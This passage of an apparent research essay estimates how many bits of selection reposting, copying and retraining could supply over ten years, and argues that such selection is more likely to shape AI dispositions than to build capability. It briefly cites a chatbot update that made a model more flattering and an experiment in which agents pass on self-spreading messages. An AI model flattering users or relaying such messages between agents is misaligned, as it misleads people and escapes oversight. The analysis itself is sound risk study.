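In this theory, an ideal function specifies the best response to every situation. Each organism has a guess at that function, scored by how often it agrees with the ideal. Each generation tries a limited number of variants of the guess, and selection depends only on their average scores. A class of functions is evolvable if selection can get close to any member of it without the required population or number of generations becoming unmanageably large as the problem grows. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) explains that a class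 is evolvable exactly when a learner could learn it using only measurements of how well various guesses correlate with the right answers.

A rule such as "respond only if A, C and F are all present" is evolvable if all combinations of conditions are equally common, but a parity rule, which depends on whether an odd number of certain switches are on, is not. If the rule involves 20 switches, a guess that has 19 of them right agrees with it exactly half the time, the same as a guess that has none right, so selection gets no useful feedback until it hits on the complete answer. By contrast, a learner that sees individual switch settings with their correct answers can work out the rule by algebra from slightly more examples than there are switches.

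Gradient descent as developers normally use it also fails on large parity rules, so the theory doesn't simply favor training over selection. The theory also covers only one fixed goal. Selection for a succession of goals can produce more complicated results, as it did in Avida, where simpler functions were rewarded too. But Valiant's organisms are scored on how well they respond, and a count of reposts is a much worse guide to whether a prompt or program works.

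### The one known success

Biological evolution produced capable optimizers without anyone directing it. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated that this took on the order of 10^41 operations, assuming that the nervous systems of all animals together performed about 10^25 operations a second for roughly a billion years. That is about 10^18 times the computation used to train Qwen3-0.6B, the small model that Hintze used to teach a child model.

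The figure is very uncertain. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that re-running the evolution of nervous systems on a computer would take 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second for a year. In 2022 the forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that Cotra had counted the animals' brains but not their environment, which a simulation would also have to compute. Cotra gave the evolution-based figure only 10 percent of the weight in her forecast. In 2022 she moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, partly because she had come to expect that less demanding kinds of training would be enough.

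Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out in 2012 a deeper problem, which is that even if intelligent life evolved on only one planet in a trillion, its inhabitants would still find that it had evolved on theirs. Our own existence therefore doesn't show that 10^41 operations would usually be enough. Animals outside our line of descent are better evidence. Octopuses and crows both solve unfamiliar problems, and the last ancestor we share with octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a simple nervous system. So the step from simple nervous systems to flexible problem-solving was probably not a fluke. Octopuses provide little evidence about earlier steps, such as the origin of life, or about the later step to human-level intelligence, which happened only once.

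Deployed outputs involve far less computation. As an invented example, suppose AI systems produce 10 billion outputs a day, and each takes 2 × 10^14 operations, about what a model with 100 billion weights needs to write 1,000 tokens. Over ten years, that would total about 7 × 10^27 operations, more than ten trillion times less than Cotra's figure. An engineer repeating evolution could avoid much of the computation by selecting for intelligence directly, but undirected selection can't do that. If selection among deployed outputs produces a capable optimizer within a decade, it will have to start with much more than evolution did.

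### Text copied every hour

In the simplest scenario, model weights stay fixed, changes to the text are blind, and people or agents copy text once an hour. Suppose that the best sixteenth of the variants leave 16 copies each and the rest leave none. This is very strong selection, worth 4 bits per generation. Ten years contain 87,600 hours, so the total is

87,600 × 4 = 350,400 bits

or about 44 kilobytes.

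For a lineage that never mixes with others, this is close to a strict upper limit. After T generations, one starting text has at most 16^T descendants. If blind changes would produce a particular design less often than once in 16^T tries, that design will probably not be among the descendants. Starting with a million texts instead of one raises the limit by only 20 bits.

Language models store far more than 44 kilobytes, or 350,400 bits. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that they can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that GPT-style models can memorize about 3.6 bits per weight. At 3.6 bits per weight, 350,400 bits would fill a network with about 97,000 weights, which is enough to recognize handwritten digits. Qwen3-0.6B, a very weak model by current standards, has 0.6 billion weights and could hold about 2.2 billion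 bits. Selection at this rate would take more than 60,000 years to supply that many.

A design doesn't need to list every weight, however. The first genome in Hintze's experiments builds and trains a whole network but takes up only about 2 kilobytes. The human genome is also much too small to specify every connection in a brain. In principle, selection could find a short training program and leave the rest to data. But someone would have to supply the data and the computing power (about 10^23 operations even for Qwen3-0.6B), and the program couldn't complete a full training run every hour. It would also have to be useful while half-written. AutoML-Zero took about a trillion evaluations to find much simpler learning programs, with engineers scoring every one.

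44 kilobytes (350,400 bits) is a lot for a prompt to an existing model. At one byte per character, it holds about 7,000 words. If the choice is only among texts that a language model might plausibly write, each character takes about 1 bit to specify, so the same number of bits could pick out a text of roughly 60,000 words, the length of a short novel. Such a text could contain detailed plans, advice and code, and the model reading it would supply the ability to use them.

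Isolating something the model already does takes far less selection. A disposition that appears once in a million outputs requires about 20 bits, or five hours of hourly copying if outputs with the disposition have a sixteenfold advantage. With a 10 percent advantage, the disposition would take 145 generations to reach half the population, or about six days.

Mixing texts could let selection exceed the 44-kilobyte limit. By MacKay's formula, a large population that mixes its texts could get a million independent yes-or-no features (125 kilobytes) right in about 2,500 generations, or 105 days of hourly copying. A long list of separate tips might come close to this ideal, since people can combine the best tips from two lists. Neural network weights are a very poor fit because the effect of each one depends on many others.

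### Changing the assumptions

Hourly copying with sixteenfold selection is unrealistically favorable. The table shows how much ten years would yield under other assumptions.

| Copying | Selection | Bits in ten years | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | Best sixteenth kept | 350,000 | 44 kilobytes |
| Hourly | The same, with half of all copies faulty | 263,000 | 33 kilobytes |
| Daily | Best sixteenth kept | 14,600 | 1.8 kilobytes |
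| Hourly | 10 percent advantage | 12,000 | 1.5 kilobytes |
| Hourly | 10 percent advantage, one copy in ten faulty | 0 | – |
| Hourly | Best sixteenth kept, mostly for irrelevant reasons | 2,400 | 300 bytes |
| Daily | Best sixteenth kept, mostly for irrelevant reasons | 100 | 13 bytes |

Changing the generation time changes the total proportionally. Copying errors matter little if selection is strong, because a text that is copied 16 times still leaves eight good copies when half are faulty. But if a text has only a 10 percent advantage, a 10 percent error rate is enough to stop progress.

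Errors also limit how much information a lineage can keep, however long it has been accumulating. Hledík and colleagues cite a result by Chris Watkins that a population without mixing can maintain only about ln(N)/μ bits, where N is the population size and μ is the error rate per position. A million texts could keep 350,000 bits only if copyists made no more than about one error per 25,000 positions. At one error per 1,000, they could keep at most about 14,000 bits. Verbatim pasting easily stays below both error rates, but new variants must then come from elsewhere.

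The last two rows of the table are based on an assumed correlation of 0.1 between popularity and usefulness. Keeping the most popular sixteenth of texts raises average popularity by 1.97 standard deviations, so average usefulness rises by only 0.197 standard deviations. If usefulness follows a bell curve, a shift of d standard deviations equals about d²/(2 ln 2) bits of selection, which is 0.028 bits here. The rest of the 4 bits selects for whatever else made those texts popular.

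Because d is squared, this kind of noise matters more than either generation time or ordinary copying errors. A correlation ten times weaker reduces the information gained by a factor of about a hundred, while generations ten times longer reduce it by a factor of ten. Nobody has measured the correlation for prompts or agent messages. If it is zero or negative, extra time doesn't help. If people prefer flattering text to useful text, selection could make useful text rarer.

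Isolating a one-in-a-million disposition takes about 20 bits, so even 100 bits is five times what is needed, provided selection acts on that disposition. But 350,000 bits is still thousands of times too few to specify the weights of a small language model. No plausible generation time, fidelity or noise level would supply enough bits to build an ability rather than steer an existing one.

### With a language model proposing the changes

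If a language model rewrites each text before passing it on, selection still supplies at most 4 bits per generation, but each improvement needs fewer bits. Finding an improvement took at most about 4.6 bits in Hu and Tang's experiments, so 350,400 bits would be enough for about 75,000 successive improvements.

No experiment suggests that a prompt can keep improving for nearly that long. GEPA reached its best prompts after fewer than a hundred rewrites, and further rounds of prompt optimization have mostly added details about particular tasks. So in this scenario, a fixed model would probably stop benefiting from better instructions before the number of bits became the main limit.

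How fast improvements spread is another limit. If each has a 10 percent advantage and must grow from one in a million to half the population before the next can build on it, ten years allow about 600 improvements with hourly copying and 25 with daily copying. Several improvements could spread at the same time if readers combined the best parts of different texts, as a language model can. But most would still die out by chance while rare, and a rewriter that saw only popular texts would learn what gets reposted, which may not be what works.

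Testing more variants at a time also has diminishing returns. Lo and Zhao show that, in the most favorable case, the speedup from testing n variants grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of n, so going from 10 variants to 1,000 would only about triple the speedup. Their agents also have an evaluator, which readers of a feed do not.

Selection could improve code more than prompts, because a program can add tools and memory that a model lacks, and anyone who runs a program gets some indication of whether it works. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents became much better at fixing real software bugs, but they hardly improved without selection by score. In an open ecosystem, users who abandon bad tools might partly replace that score. Ten years of such selection could plausibly produce much better agent software, but the language model inside it would do most of the planning, and programmers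 would make many of the changes on purpose.

### With retraining at each release

Now suppose that developers train each new model partly on outputs that people picked, so that people's choices also affect the weights. A release every six months gives 20 rounds of selection in ten years. If people choose among four options, an output's share can at most quadruple in each round, which is 2 bits. Twenty rounds then supply at most 40 bits, twice as many as a one-in-a-million disposition needs to become common.

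Fresh human data can prevent this. If AI text makes up 24 percent of the training data, about its share of web pages, a rare output needs a fitness above about 4.2 to become more common on its own. Choosing among four options can give it a fitness of at most 4. Reposting on the open web is therefore unlikely to make a rare disposition common this way, unless models trained on the posts learn something broader than the posts contain.

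Ratings that a company uses directly are much more powerful, because gradient descent can combine millions of choices. Suppose 500 million users each compare two answers once a year. Each comparison supplies at most 1 bit, so ten years supply up to 5 billion bits. This is more than twice what Qwen3-0.6B could store, so the bit count no longer rules out building a capable network.

The real amount would be much smaller, because many comparisons repeat what others have already shown. Qwen3-0.6B had also already trained on about 36 trillion tokens of text. At even 2 bits per token, that is 72 trillion bits, about 14,000 times as many as the comparisons could provide. A model learns facts, languages and ways of solving problems from that text, while the comparisons mainly show which of two answers people prefer when the model could already write both.

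Twenty rounds also leave little room for long chains of improvements that depend on one another, although each round can change the model's behavior a great deal, as the GPT-4o update did. This scenario could produce a highly capable system with a disposition nobody chose, but the capability would come from the developer's training, and the undirected part of the process would have shaped only the disposition.

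### The earlier cases compared

The earlier cases fit this pattern. The table shows how many variants or attempts each process evaluated, what supplied most of the useful information, and what the process produced.

| Case | Evaluations | Main source of information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koza's multiplexer | 40,000 programs | Score with partial credit | Fixed circuit |
| AutoML-Zero | About a trillion programs | Engineers' score on image problems | Program that learns by gradient descent |
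| Avida, with simpler functions rewarded | 12 million programs per population | Series of graded rewards | Program that compares two numbers |
| Self-copiers in random code | 5 million programs per copier | Chance and programs rewriting one another | Program that copies itself |
| DarwinTunes | 50,480 loops | Listeners' ratings | Pleasant eight-second loops |
| Picbreeder's skull | 1,100 images | Users' eye for interesting shapes | Picture |
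| Wheel experiment | 25 attempts per chain | Measured speeds and students' intuition | Faster wheel |
| GEPA on HotpotQA | 6,871 rollouts | Language model and graders' comments | Better prompt |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 rounds | Language model and benchmark score | Better coding agent |
| *Mind Viruses*, chain of agents | 130 messages, several trials each | Language model and infection rates | Message that agents pass on |
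| Hintze's population of small networks | Up to 1,700 training runs | Success at copying | Accurate self-copier |
| GPT-4o update | Not published | Users' ratings and other reward signals | More flattering chatbot |
| Animal evolution | About 10^41 operations | Survival and reproduction | Animals that plan |

The number of evaluations is a poor predictor of how capable the product is. The wheel chains needed only 25 because the students already had some idea of how objects move, and the Darwin Gödel Machine needed 80 rounds because a trained model wrote the edits. AutoML-Zero began with empty programs and needed about a trillion evaluations.

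Except for animal evolution, every case that produced something able to search for solutions used a score designed by an engineer, a trained model, or both. The undirected cases that began without a trained model produced copiers and parasites. Those cases may not have run long enough or in varied enough environments, so they don't rule out undirected selection on computers going further. But nobody has yet seen it produce even a narrow optimizer from scratch, which makes a general one within ten years very unlikely.

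### Compared with deliberate AI development

Companies building AI on purpose are likely to produce capable optimizers much sooner. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

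Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, largely because AI is doing more of the research. From this they calculate a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied a less than 4 percent chance of such a speedup by November. Several simpler extrapolations have the superhuman researcher arriving between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

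By the end of 2027, hourly selection among texts would have accumulated at most about 38,000 bits, less than 5 kilobytes, and releases every six months would have allowed about two rounds of retraining. A forecast that changed this much in three months could change again, but even if the superhuman researcher arrived five years late, at the end of 2032, the text lineage would have accumulated at most about 27 kilobytes.

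Directed search also gets more out of each trial. Lo and Zhao describe OpenAI's announcement on September 8, 2026, that about 10,000 of its agents had produced a proposed resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in about 88 hours. The agents tried different approaches, shared partial results and built on the promising ones, much as an evolving population does. But they also had a fixed goal and could spend another 17 hours having a computer check the proof. Selection by reposting has no comparable way to check whether a convincing proof is correct.

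As developers make models more capable, they also change what undirected selection can affect. Isolating a disposition that appears once in a million outputs takes about 20 bits of selection whether the model is weak or superhuman, but a text that elicits the disposition would have far greater effects if the model were superhuman. Within ten years, undirected selection is therefore much more likely to influence what capable AI systems try to do than to make AI systems capable.
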